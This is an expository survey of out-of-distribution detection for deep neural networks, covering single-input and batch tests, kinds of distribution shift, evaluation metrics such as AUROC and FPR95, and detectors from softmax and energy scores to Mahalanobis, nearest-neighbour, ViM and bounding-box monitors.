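# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to deep networks, singly and in batches

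## What it means for an input or a batch to be out of distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when the inputs to a machine-learning model no longer resemble its training data. It matters most for deep neural networks, models that pass an input through many layers of numerical operations whose settings are learned from examples. Testing justifies trusting such a network only on inputs from the same source as its training data. Researchers call these inputs in-distribution (ID). A detector can compare the training distribution with one input (single-input detection) or with a set of inputs (batch detection).

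Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a classifier that reads traffic signs for a car sold in Europe. The designers of such a classifier choose a fixed list of classes, such as "stop", "give way" and "speed limit 50", and train the network on labelled photographs of each. If the car then passes a Chinese sign, the network has no output for "none of these". A standard image classifier predicts one of its training classes for any input, as Sun and Lampert (2019) point out in *KS(conf)*.

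The last steps of the computation explain this. Near the end, the network has reduced the photograph to a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the input: a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and a typical network might condense them to 512. The final layer converts the feature vector into logits, one raw number per class. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

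pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 5, 2 and 1 for the three signs give softmax probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The exponential turns a modest lead into near-certainty, and the probabilities must add up to one even when no class fits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its top class an average probability of 91%. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) singles out inputs that are far from the training data but classified with high probability as the ones to detect.

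### One input at a time

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, state the single-input problem as follows. Let P be the distribution of the training images and Q some other distribution. Each image that arrives in operation comes from P or from Q, and a hidden marker records which. The detector has the image x but not the marker, and its job is to recover the marker. In practice it computes a score s(x), a single number, and compares it with a threshold τ:

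raise an alarm if s(x) > τ; otherwise accept x.

Under this convention, a high score means an abnormal input. Many papers use the opposite convention. For instance, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score is the largest softmax probability, so a low value suggests an abnormal input.

An alarm on a single image lets the user act immediately, because it concerns the image being processed now, but it is fairly weak evidence that the image is out of distribution. A distribution is a property of a source, and one image can be a plausible draw from two different sources. A photograph taken at dusk might belong to a daytime collection or to a night drive, and where P and Q overlap, no score can always determine which one an image came from. The alarm also doesn't establish that the predicted label is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*,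 argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the incorrect predictions it discards, which is a different test from whether it detects unfamiliar inputs.

### A batch at a time

For batches the question becomes a statistical hypothesis test. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, start from a sample of the training distribution p and an unlabelled sample from the distribution q that the model meets in use. They then test

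H₀: p = q against Hₐ: p ≠ q.

H₀ is the null hypothesis, the default that the user rejects only when the evidence against it is strong enough. A two-sample test is a procedure that uses a pair of samples to decide between the two hypotheses. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) ask the same question about a stream of data, where the batch is a window of the k most recent inputs. They also ask how small k can be while still providing enough data to decide.

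The two problems coincide at k = 1. Rabanser and colleagues note that their task reduces to anomaly detection when there is a single test example, and *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) writes the one-sample case as the same pair of hypotheses. Single-input and batch detection therefore differ mostly in the amount of evidence, which affects the kind of conclusion a user may draw.

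A user who rejects H₀ learns that the source of the data has changed, but not which inputs are odd. Ten ruined photographs among a hundred can lead to rejection, and so can a slight haze over all hundred. Rabanser and colleagues state that their framework cannot decide whether any given sample is in or out of distribution. Failing to reject H₀ is weaker evidence still, because the batch may have been too small to reveal the difference. A batch test also cannot replace a check on each input, because one strange sign among a thousand ordinary ones will barely move the statistics of the batch.

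A batch can be abnormal even if every member looks normal. If the car's camera delivers nothing but stop signs for an hour, something has clearly gone wrong, even though each photograph shows a normal stop sign. Sun and Lampert give the example of a supermarket where customers suddenly buy only the cheap products. An outlier detector would notice an unknown product but miss the disappearance of the expensive ones. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2019) gives a similar example with credit cards, where one 75-dollar purchase at a shop attracts no attention but a run of identical purchases suggests fraud. An experiment in *One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection* (2013) uses 47 normal groups of roughly 300 points each and three abnormal groups. The points in the abnormal groups come from the same four normal types but in different proportions, so a detector that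 judges each point alone cannot identify these groups.

Both kinds of detection are checks that run while the system operates. Verifying an input or a batch against the training distribution means comparing data with data, whereas formal verification is a mathematical proof that software has a stated property, which engineers would normally complete before release. Sun and Lampert observed in 2019 that formal methods were established for device drivers but still at an early stage for machine learning. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* lists the difficulty of complete verification as one reason to monitor networks at run time. In the process Hodge and colleagues describe for bringing a safety-critical system into service, independent testers verify the model before deployment, and monitoring afterwards checks whether the assumptions behind that approval still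 hold.

### What can shift, and how far

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish two broad kinds of change. Semantic shift is a change in content, typically a class absent from training, such as the Chinese sign. Covariate shift is a change in appearance that doesn't change the correct labels. A stop sign at night, in fog or through a scratched lens is still a stop sign. Hodge and colleagues attribute covariate shift to faults in sensors or software, conditions harsher than the designers anticipated, and sampling bias in the original data.

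The formal definitions do not quite agree. Hodge and colleagues and Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, both define covariate shift as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed. Wang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed, whereas Yang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels, and add that this naturally changes P(X) too. The second definition is more useful for detection, because a detector in operation has only inputs, not labels. If P(X) stayed fixed, any score computed from the inputs would have the same distribution before and after the shift, and no method could detect the shift.

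A batch can also be out of distribution because its class proportions have changed, which is called label shift. Images from a mountain road may include far more bend warnings than the training set, with no new kind of sign and no change in how any sign looks. Rabanser and colleagues simulate label shift by removing part of one class from the test data. It is a milder form of the stop-sign case, and only a comparison of batches is suited to detecting it.

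Yang and colleagues call it controversial whether a detector should flag covariate shift, since a good model should handle some of it. A sign reader, for example, should still work at dusk, and an alarm at every change in the light would defeat the detector's purpose. They define OOD inputs as those to which the model cannot generalise or to which nobody wants it to, so the answer depends on the application. In medical imaging, a designer may reasonably want the model to refuse anything that departs from its training data. Most research has taken the opposite approach, and Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, criticise it for considering only semantic shift.

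Even for a fixed application, it can be unclear which inputs count as OOD. Hodge and colleagues describe a rare European road sign that appears in only a few training images. The car is designed to work in conditions that include this sign, but the network may never have learned it, so they count it as OOD with respect to the model. The distinction is even less clear for foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very large and varied data. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, explain that for CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, differing from the training data no longer identifies the inputs that users want to reject. Researchers who work with such models instead define an OOD image as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has named.

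OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data. For a traffic-sign classifier, a speed-limit sign showing a number that isn't in the training set is near-OOD, because it closely resembles the known classes, and a photograph of a kitchen is far-OOD. There is no agreed line between the two, but the choice of test data depends heavily on the difference. Miyai and colleagues note that the usual benchmark for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, takes its OOD images from other datasets with very different content, which may make those images easy to tell apart from ImageNet's. Newer benchmarks divide ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown.

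### Neighbouring tasks

Several research communities have worked on versions of this problem. According to Yang and colleagues, anomaly detection models normal data without dividing it into classes, and is commonly used in industrial inspection. Novelty detection looks for inputs outside every training class. Open-set recognition, a term Wang and colleagues trace to work from 2012, requires a classifier to reject unknown classes and still classify the known ones correctly. OOD detection for classifiers has the same two requirements and differs mainly in its benchmarks. Hendrycks and Gimpel set out the task for deep networks in 2016, and Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017. The boundary with open-set recognition has since faded. Miyai and colleagues found only one open-set paper that used image-text models in a count of leading venues up to April 2025, and they treat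 the two fields as merged. Misclassification detection remains distinct because it looks for errors on ID inputs, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

### Measuring a detector

The most common measure of a single-input detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more abnormal score than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three OOD images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three ID images score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the OOD image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89. The AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods.

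A detector's measured performance depends on the choice of OOD data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to tag parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text and then tried to detect words from other sources. The AUROC was 0.80 when the OOD data were tweets, but only 0.61 when they were weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose.

A deployed detector needs a threshold, and the more concrete measure is then the false-alarm rate, the share of in-distribution inputs that trigger an alarm. With a camera that delivers one in-distribution image per second, a 5% rate means 180 false alarms an hour.

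FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. In one comparison by Liang and colleagues, the baseline score had an AUROC of 0.953 but an FPR95 of 34.7%. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still miss about a third of OOD inputs at this threshold.

FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" and is easily mistaken for a false-alarm rate. Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as the positive class, so a "false positive" is an OOD input wrongly accepted, and FPR95 is a miss rate. The false-alarm rate, the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD, is 5% at that threshold by construction. Sun and Lampert, however, use "false positive rate" for false alarms, so anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which class counts as positive.

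In a batch test, the p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose 10% of the training photographs show stop signs, and six of the 20 independent photographs in a batch do. If the proportion were still 10%, a batch would contain six or more stop-sign photographs about 1.1% of the time, so the p-value is 0.011. The p-value is neither the probability that nothing has changed nor a measure of how harmful a change is. The user chooses a significance level beforehand and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it, which limits the false-alarm rate per batch to that level. Rabanser and colleagues use a level of 0.05.

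Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference. For example, a test at the 0.05 level that counts the stop signs in a batch of 20 rejects the null hypothesis when there are five or more. If the true share of stop signs rises from 10% to 30%, the power of this test is 76%. With a batch of 50, the power is 96%.

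## Scores from a classifier's outputs

Checking a single input takes the least computation when the detector reuses numbers that the classifier already computes. Most detectors of this kind are post-hoc, meaning that an engineer can add them to a trained network without retraining it.

### Softmax probability and ODIN

The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, known as the maximum softmax probability, becomes an abnormality score when its sign is reversed:

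s(x) = −maxᵢ pᵢ(x).

This method works if the probability is usually lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, even if it isn't an accurate measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their digit classifier images of printed letters, its average top probability was 92%, but the AUROC was 0.85 because digits usually scored higher. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached 0.95 against photographs of scenes. OOD inputs closely related to the training data were harder to detect. A text classifier trained on 15 newsgroups reached only 0.75 against posts from five others.

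ODIN, the 2017 detector of Liang and colleagues, keeps the softmax probability but changes two steps in its calculation. It first divides the logits z by a temperature T:

pᵢ(x; T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Ordinary softmax has T = 1, and Liang and colleagues tried values up to 1,000. A high temperature helps because it removes the penalty that ordinary softmax gives an input with a close second class. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 10 for "dog", 8 for "cat" and −4 for "truck", while an OOD image gets 9, 1 and 1. In both cases the top logit exceeds the average of the others by 8, but the top probabilities are 0.88 for the dog and 0.999 for the OOD image. At T = 1,000 both are 0.335, because the score depends almost entirely on this average gap, which Liang and colleagues found to be larger for ID images.

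The second step changes the image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T)).

Here p_max is the top probability, and the gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise it. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. To a first approximation, log p_max rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Those gradients tended to be larger for ID images, so the ID scores rose more and the gap between ID and OOD scores widened. The method requires a backward pass to find the gradient and a second forward pass to score the altered image.

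On a CIFAR-10 classifier tested with crops from ImageNet photographs, ODIN cut the FPR95 from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, an advantage a deployed detector wouldn't have, although they report that the choice of tuning images made little difference. ODIN helped little with near-OOD inputs. When the team trained a classifier on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs, and tested it on the other 20, ODIN cut the FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

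### Keeping the size of the logits

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, notes that this normalisation discards the absolute size of the logits. Three sets of logits for a three-class sign reader show what is lost:

| Logits | Top probability | Largest logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.0 |
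| 4, −4, −5 | 0.9995 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 10, 10, 1 | 0.5000 | 10 | 10.7 |

The second row is the first with 6 subtracted from every logit, so the softmax probabilities are identical. Raising the temperature doesn't help, because the differences between logits are the same in both rows at any T. The last two columns do separate the rows, and each is the basis of a detector.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the largest logit:

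s(x) = −maxᵢ zᵢ(x).

They were concerned with classifiers that have hundreds of classes, many of them similar. Such a classifier may split its probability among several similar classes, so an ordinary ID image gets a low top probability and the softmax baseline flags it as OOD. The third row of the table shows an example.

For a network trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 categories, scoring inputs by the largest logit raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. Against real scenes from 69 other categories, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, the two scores performed almost identically.

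Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits. Their score, which takes its name from the free energy of physics, is

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T),

usually with T = 1. That makes it the negative of the log-sum-exp in the table, so the energies of the three rows are −10.0, −4.0 and −10.7. The second input has the highest energy and is the most suspicious. Many later papers report −E, so that a high value means a normal input.

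A short identity connects the two approaches. At T = 1,

log p_max(x) = z_max(x) + E(x),

where z_max is the largest logit. A familiar input tends to have a high z_max and a low E, and adding them cancels much of the signal. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an OOD photograph of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

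Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of training images because it raises the logit of the correct class. This argument is incomplete because the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding a constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not the loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine the energy. Larger logits for familiar images have been observed in many trained networks, but this needn't hold for every design.

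In the original tests on CIFAR-10, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six OOD datasets.

### Which class, or none of them

The table also separates doubt about which known class applies from doubt about whether any does. The first kind appears in the third row, where the network responds strongly to two classes, as it might to a dirty speed-limit sign that could read 50 or 60. The other kind appears in the second row, where one class is far ahead of its rivals but no logit is large, as might happen with a foreign sign.

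Softmax probabilities describe only uncertainty among the known classes, because they sum to one across those classes. A low top probability is still useful for finding likely mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top probability to separate correct from incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.93. The largest logit and the energy are better suited to measuring whether an input belongs to any known class, but they measure this indirectly. An unknown object that shares strong visual features with a known class can still produce a large logit.

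### Changing the features before scoring

The next group of detectors changes the calculation just before the logits. The final layer computes

z = Wh + b,

where h is the feature vector, W holds the weights that connect each feature to each class, and b holds one constant per class. Researchers call the individual numbers in h activations. ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE each alter h or W and then usually compute the energy from the new logits.

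Sun, Guo and Li (2021) noticed that OOD images produced unusually high activations in a few units of a network trained on ImageNet, which inflated the logits and made the images look in-distribution. Their method, *ReAct*, replaces each activation hᵢ with min(hᵢ, c), where c is set so that 90% of activations on ID data lie below it. This reduces activations slightly on ID images and more on OOD images.

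Sun and colleagues trace the high values partly to batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit using the mean and variance of the training data. Those statistics don't fit OOD data. When they recalculated the statistics on a batch of OOD images, the abnormal pattern disappeared. But networks with other kinds of normalisation showed similar patterns, so batch normalisation can't be the whole cause.

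The main test of ReAct used ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and four OOD collections showing plants, scenes and textures. ReAct reduced the FPR95 of the energy score from 58.4% to 31.4%. The result depends on the clipping limit c. With c at the 65th percentile, the FPR95 rose to 74.6%, worse than with no clipping. Clipping at the 90th percentile also lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by classifying accepted images with their original activations.

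*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) removes weights instead. It averages weight times activation over the training data to measure how much each feature contributes to each class, then keeps the weights with the largest average contributions and sets the rest to zero. The logits for an ID image depend mostly on the weights that remain. An OOD image also activates many units that normally matter little, and their contributions add random variation to the logits. Removing these contributions narrows the spread of OOD scores, so they overlap less with ID scores. In the same ImageNet test, DICE had an FPR95 of 34.8%, or 27.3% when combined with ReAct.

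ASH, short for activation shaping, needs no statistics from the training data. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set the smallest activations of each image to zero, often as many as 90% of them. One variant stops there. Another gives all the remaining activations the same value, and a third, ASH-S, multiplies them by exp(r), where

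r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the activations kept).

ASH-S reached an FPR95 of 22.8% in the ImageNet test. This was puzzling, since ReAct reduces the largest activations and ASH-S amplifies them.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, offered an explanation by testing the two steps of ASH-S separately. Removing small activations made detection worse in their tests, while multiplying by exp(r) improved it. The multiplier helps because it tends to be larger for ID images. On the networks they studied, ID activations were more even than OOD activations, so the largest ones made up a smaller share of the total. Suppose the activations of two images both add up to 10, and the largest ones add up to 5 in the ID image and 6.25 in the OOD image. Then r is 2 for the ID image and 1.6 for the OOD image, and the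 multipliers are about 7.4 and 5.0.

Because Xu and colleagues found that removing activations did harm, their method, SCALE, keeps every activation and multiplies them all by exp(r). This leaves the order of the logits unchanged, apart from any effect of the constants b, and accuracy in their ImageNet test stayed at 76.2%. Djurisic and colleagues had found that removing activations helped a little even without scaling, so the harm isn't universal. Still, both sets of results indicate that most of the improvement comes from scaling.

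SCALE lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 38.4% to 16.5% on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, the FPR95 fell from 68.6% to 59.8%, so the detector still accepted more than half of them.

These methods also depend on the design of the network. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, tested them on Swin-B, an image classifier that is a transformer rather than a convolutional network. The average FPR95 was 61% for the softmax baseline, 78% for energy, 98% for SCALE and 99% for ASH-S. The AUROC of ASH-S was 0.17, far below chance, so it usually rated OOD images as more normal than ID images. A likely reason is that the final features of a Swin network can be negative, whereas Xu and colleagues assumed in their analysis that activations are never negative. When some are negative, the ratio r no longer measures how evenly the activations are spread.

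*DAVIS* also introduces a detector that recovers information from an earlier step. In a typical convolutional network, each feature is the average of a grid of activations that cover different parts of the image. A 49-cell grid containing one 49 and 48 zeros has the same average as a grid of ones. DAVIS distinguishes the two grids by replacing the average with the maximum, or by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average. Combined with SCALE on ResNet-50, it cut the FPR95 by about 8% in relative terms. Its best result on Swin-B, an FPR95 of 37%, used distances between feature vectors instead of logits.

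The same group's other detector, *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), uses similar statistics. It limits extreme values, adds the statistics up across the grids and multiplies an existing score, such as −E, by the total. With ReAct on ResNet-50, Catalyst had an FPR95 of 17.0%, compared with 21.9% for SCALE. Its gains were marginal in distinguishing CIFAR-10 from the similar images of CIFAR-100. There is still no general rule for choosing among these changes, and *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) focuses on when a change to the features should improve detection at all.

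### Several predictions instead of one

Another approach obtains several predictions for the same input and measures how much they differ. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and the Monte Carlo version also leaves it on when the network is in use, so repeated passes give different predictions.

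If M predictions have probabilities p₁ to p_M and average p̄, a common measure of their disagreement is

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ),

where H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Suppose two networks both give a sign a 50% chance of reading 50 and a 50% chance of reading 60. The average is evenly split, but the disagreement is zero: both networks find the sign ambiguous. If one network is certain of 50 and the other is certain of 60, the average is the same but the disagreement is log 2, or 0.69. The training data have not settled how to treat this input, which is a reason to suspect that it is unfamiliar.

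*Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026) says that ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout take a lot of computation and often require changes to training. An ensemble of five networks takes roughly five times the computation of one, in training and for every input, and five times the storage. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training and storage but still needs many passes per input. It also requires a network trained with dropout, which rules out many existing models, including the main ones in the ODIN experiments.

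Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than it appears, because they learn from the same images, usually share a design and must choose from the same list of classes. If a red-bordered circle always meant a speed limit in the training data, all five networks may confidently read an unfamiliar red-bordered sign as a speed limit. If each network had a 30% chance of making this mistake independently, all five would make it together only about 0.2% of the time. If they all rely on the same feature, the figure could be close to 30%, and measuring their disagreement would not reveal the mistake.

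## Distances between feature vectors

A classifier discards information when it turns a feature vector into logits. For ImageNet, ResNet-50 computes 1,000 logits from 2,048 features, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. An unfamiliar image may differ from the training data mainly in those directions. Distance-based detectors therefore use the features themselves. They pass the training images through the network once, store the feature vectors or a summary of them, and score a new input by the distance from its feature vector to the stored vectors or summary.

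### The Mahalanobis score

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, although features may vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in its direction. Suppose a network has two features with mean zero and covariance matrix

V = diag(4, 0.25).

The features are then uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance is hᵀV⁻¹h, which is 2²/4 = 1 for (2, 0) and 2²/0.25 = 16 for (0, 2). Their Mahalanobis distances are therefore 1 and 4, the number of standard deviations between each point and the mean.

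Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a detector. For each class c, they average the feature vectors of its N_c training images:

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ hᵢ, summed over the images of class c.

They then estimate one covariance matrix for all classes, using each image's deviation from the mean of its own class yᵢ:

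V = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ_yᵢ)(hᵢ − μ_yᵢ)ᵀ.

The score is the squared distance to the closest class mean:

s(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, shaped like an ellipsoid, and that all the clouds have the same size and orientation. The classes share the matrix V partly because, with 2,048 features, it has about 2.1 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from the roughly 1,300 images in a typical ImageNet class. Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian shape by showing that such clouds give exactly the softmax formula for the class probabilities. The converse doesn't hold, since a softmax classifier can work well on features that are not Gaussian.

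For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested with photographs of house numbers, the plain score had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for the softmax baseline and 13.5% for ODIN. Lee and colleagues reduced the plain score's FPR95 to 3.6% by applying an ODIN-style change to the image and combining the scores from several layers. Most later work omits both steps and uses only the features just before the logits.

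### Correcting for irrelevant directions and for length

The squared distance adds up deviations in every direction, including those in which ID and OOD inputs don't differ. In each of those directions, the squared deviation averages about 1 for either kind of input. A hundred of them add about 100 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 14 if they vary independently. If an OOD input lies four standard deviations from the mean in one informative direction, that direction adds only 16, little more than the random variation from the other hundred.

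Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10. The two sets differed clearly in the 120 directions with the largest variance and hardly at all in the rest. Their relative Mahalanobis score fits one more Gaussian to all the training features regardless of class, with mean μ₀ and covariance V₀, and subtracts the distance to it:

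s(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μ_c) − (h − μ₀)ᵀ V₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀).

In directions that don't distinguish the classes, the two terms are almost equal and cancel. The AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81, about the same as the softmax baseline's 0.80. On a test with bacterial DNA sequences, it rose from 0.53 to 0.69. On CIFAR-100, the correction no longer helped when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained vision transformer on the ID classes. The plain score reached 0.944 and the relative score 0.931. They suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant features.

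Variation in the length of feature vectors causes a different problem. If a class were Gaussian in a thousand or so dimensions, its feature vectors would have nearly the same length. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that in many networks the lengths vary much more than this, both within and between classes. In one Swin transformer, long feature vectors received high outlier scores and short ones low scores, whether the images were ID or OOD. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the detector could accept them as normal.

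Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and to do the same to each new input's feature vector. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and results improved on 41 of the 44 classifiers. Two of the three exceptions were networks whose feature lengths were already regular. On the Swin transformer, normalising reduced the number of failures from 10 to 0 in 17 tests with simple synthetic images.

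### Nearest neighbours

A Gaussian has only one centre, but the features of a class may form several clusters. The class "speed limit 50", for example, might have one cluster for painted signs and another for illuminated electronic ones. The class mean then lies in the empty space between them, and an unfamiliar input whose features fall at the mean would get the lowest possible Mahalanobis score.

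Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid this by assuming no particular shape. They store the feature vectors of the training images, each divided by its length. A new input's score is the distance from its normalised vector to the k-th nearest stored vector. An input between the two clusters of speed-limit signs would be far from both and get a high score. Using the k-th neighbour rather than the closest one prevents a single odd training image from making its surroundings look normal. For ImageNet they used k = 1,000.

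The method still assumes that distance in the chosen feature space is meaningful, which requires normalising the vectors. ID images tended to have longer feature vectors in these networks, so two ID vectors could be far apart just because they were long. Without normalisation, the FPR95 on ImageNet was about 99%.

On a standard ResNet-50, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 87.4% for the Mahalanobis score. The nearest-neighbour results varied widely between OOD datasets. The detector accepted only 11% of texture images as in-distribution, but 78% of the scenes in Places.

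### ViM

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines a distance with the logits. It assumes that the features of ID images lie close to a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the full feature space. After shifting the origin to absorb the constants in the final layer, the method finds the directions in which the training features extend furthest. The residual r(x) is the part of a feature vector outside those directions.

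The length of the residual becomes the logit of an extra "none of these" class, after multiplication by a constant α. This constant is the average top logit on the training data divided by the average residual length, which puts the new logit on the same scale as the others. The score is the softmax probability of the extra class, and it ranks inputs in the same order as

s(x) = α‖r(x)‖ + E(x),

where E(x) is the energy score at T = 1. Suppose the average top logit is 10 and the average residual length is 0.5, so α is 20. An input with an energy of −10 and a residual of 0.5 scores 10 − 10 = 0, and the extra class gets a probability of 0.5. With the same logits and a residual of 0.8, the score is 6 and the probability is 0.998.

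The residual alone does not reflect which class the input resembles. Wang and colleagues say this is why it did worse on photographs of plants, where species differ only subtly. On one large convolutional network, ViM had an average AUROC of 0.909, against 0.866 for the best of the other methods they tested. In Müller and Hein's comparison, ViM's average FPR95 was 41.9%, behind only the normalised versions of the Mahalanobis scores and, by a tenth of a percentage point, the relative score.

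### One-class methods

One-class methods suit anomaly detection, where the normal data have no classes. They draw a single boundary around the normal examples. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) often uses the score

s(x) = ρ − Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−γ‖h − hᵢ‖²).

Each term in the sum is large when the new input is close to training example i. Training determines the weights wᵢ and the offset ρ, and most weights become zero. Only the examples with non-zero weights, called support vectors, need to be stored. The parameter ν sets the maximum share of training examples that fall outside the boundary and the minimum share that become support vectors. The boundary can take almost any shape, but the user must choose γ, which sets how quickly each example's influence fades with distance. In a test by Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-10 features, the one-class SVM had an FPR95 of 52.3%, compared with 11.1%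 for nearest neighbours on the same features.

Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, trains the network along with the boundary. It assumes that a network can map all normal data into a small ball. In the simpler version of the method, training minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W‖²,

where F is the network, c is the centre of the ball and the last term penalises large weights W. The score is the squared distance from F(x) to c. *One-Class Classification* (2021) also gives a version that learns a radius and lets some training examples fall outside it.

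A useless network can minimise this objective. According to *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021), a network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input. If that output equals the centre c, the loss is zero, but the detector cannot tell inputs apart. Designers prevent this collapse by fixing the centre in advance and restricting the network's constants and activation functions. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) replaces the restrictions on the network with extra training terms, one of which penalises outputs that vary too little within a small batch. Another weakness, according to *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026), is that the centre and radius are set by rules of thumb and may be far from the best values.

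### Bounding boxes

A bounding-box monitor records the range of each unit's activation. The original version, from *Outside the Box* (2019), collects the activations of each class's correctly classified training images at a chosen layer and divides them into clusters. For each cluster, it stores the minimum and maximum of every unit, which define a box. It raises an alarm if a new input's activations lie outside every box for the predicted class. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) uses boxes rather than more flexible shapes, such as general polyhedra, partly because boxes are efficient to build, store and check.

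A box ignores correlations between units. If two units always rise together, the training points lie along a diagonal, but the box also includes the empty corners on either side of that diagonal. A Mahalanobis detector would flag an input in one of those corners.

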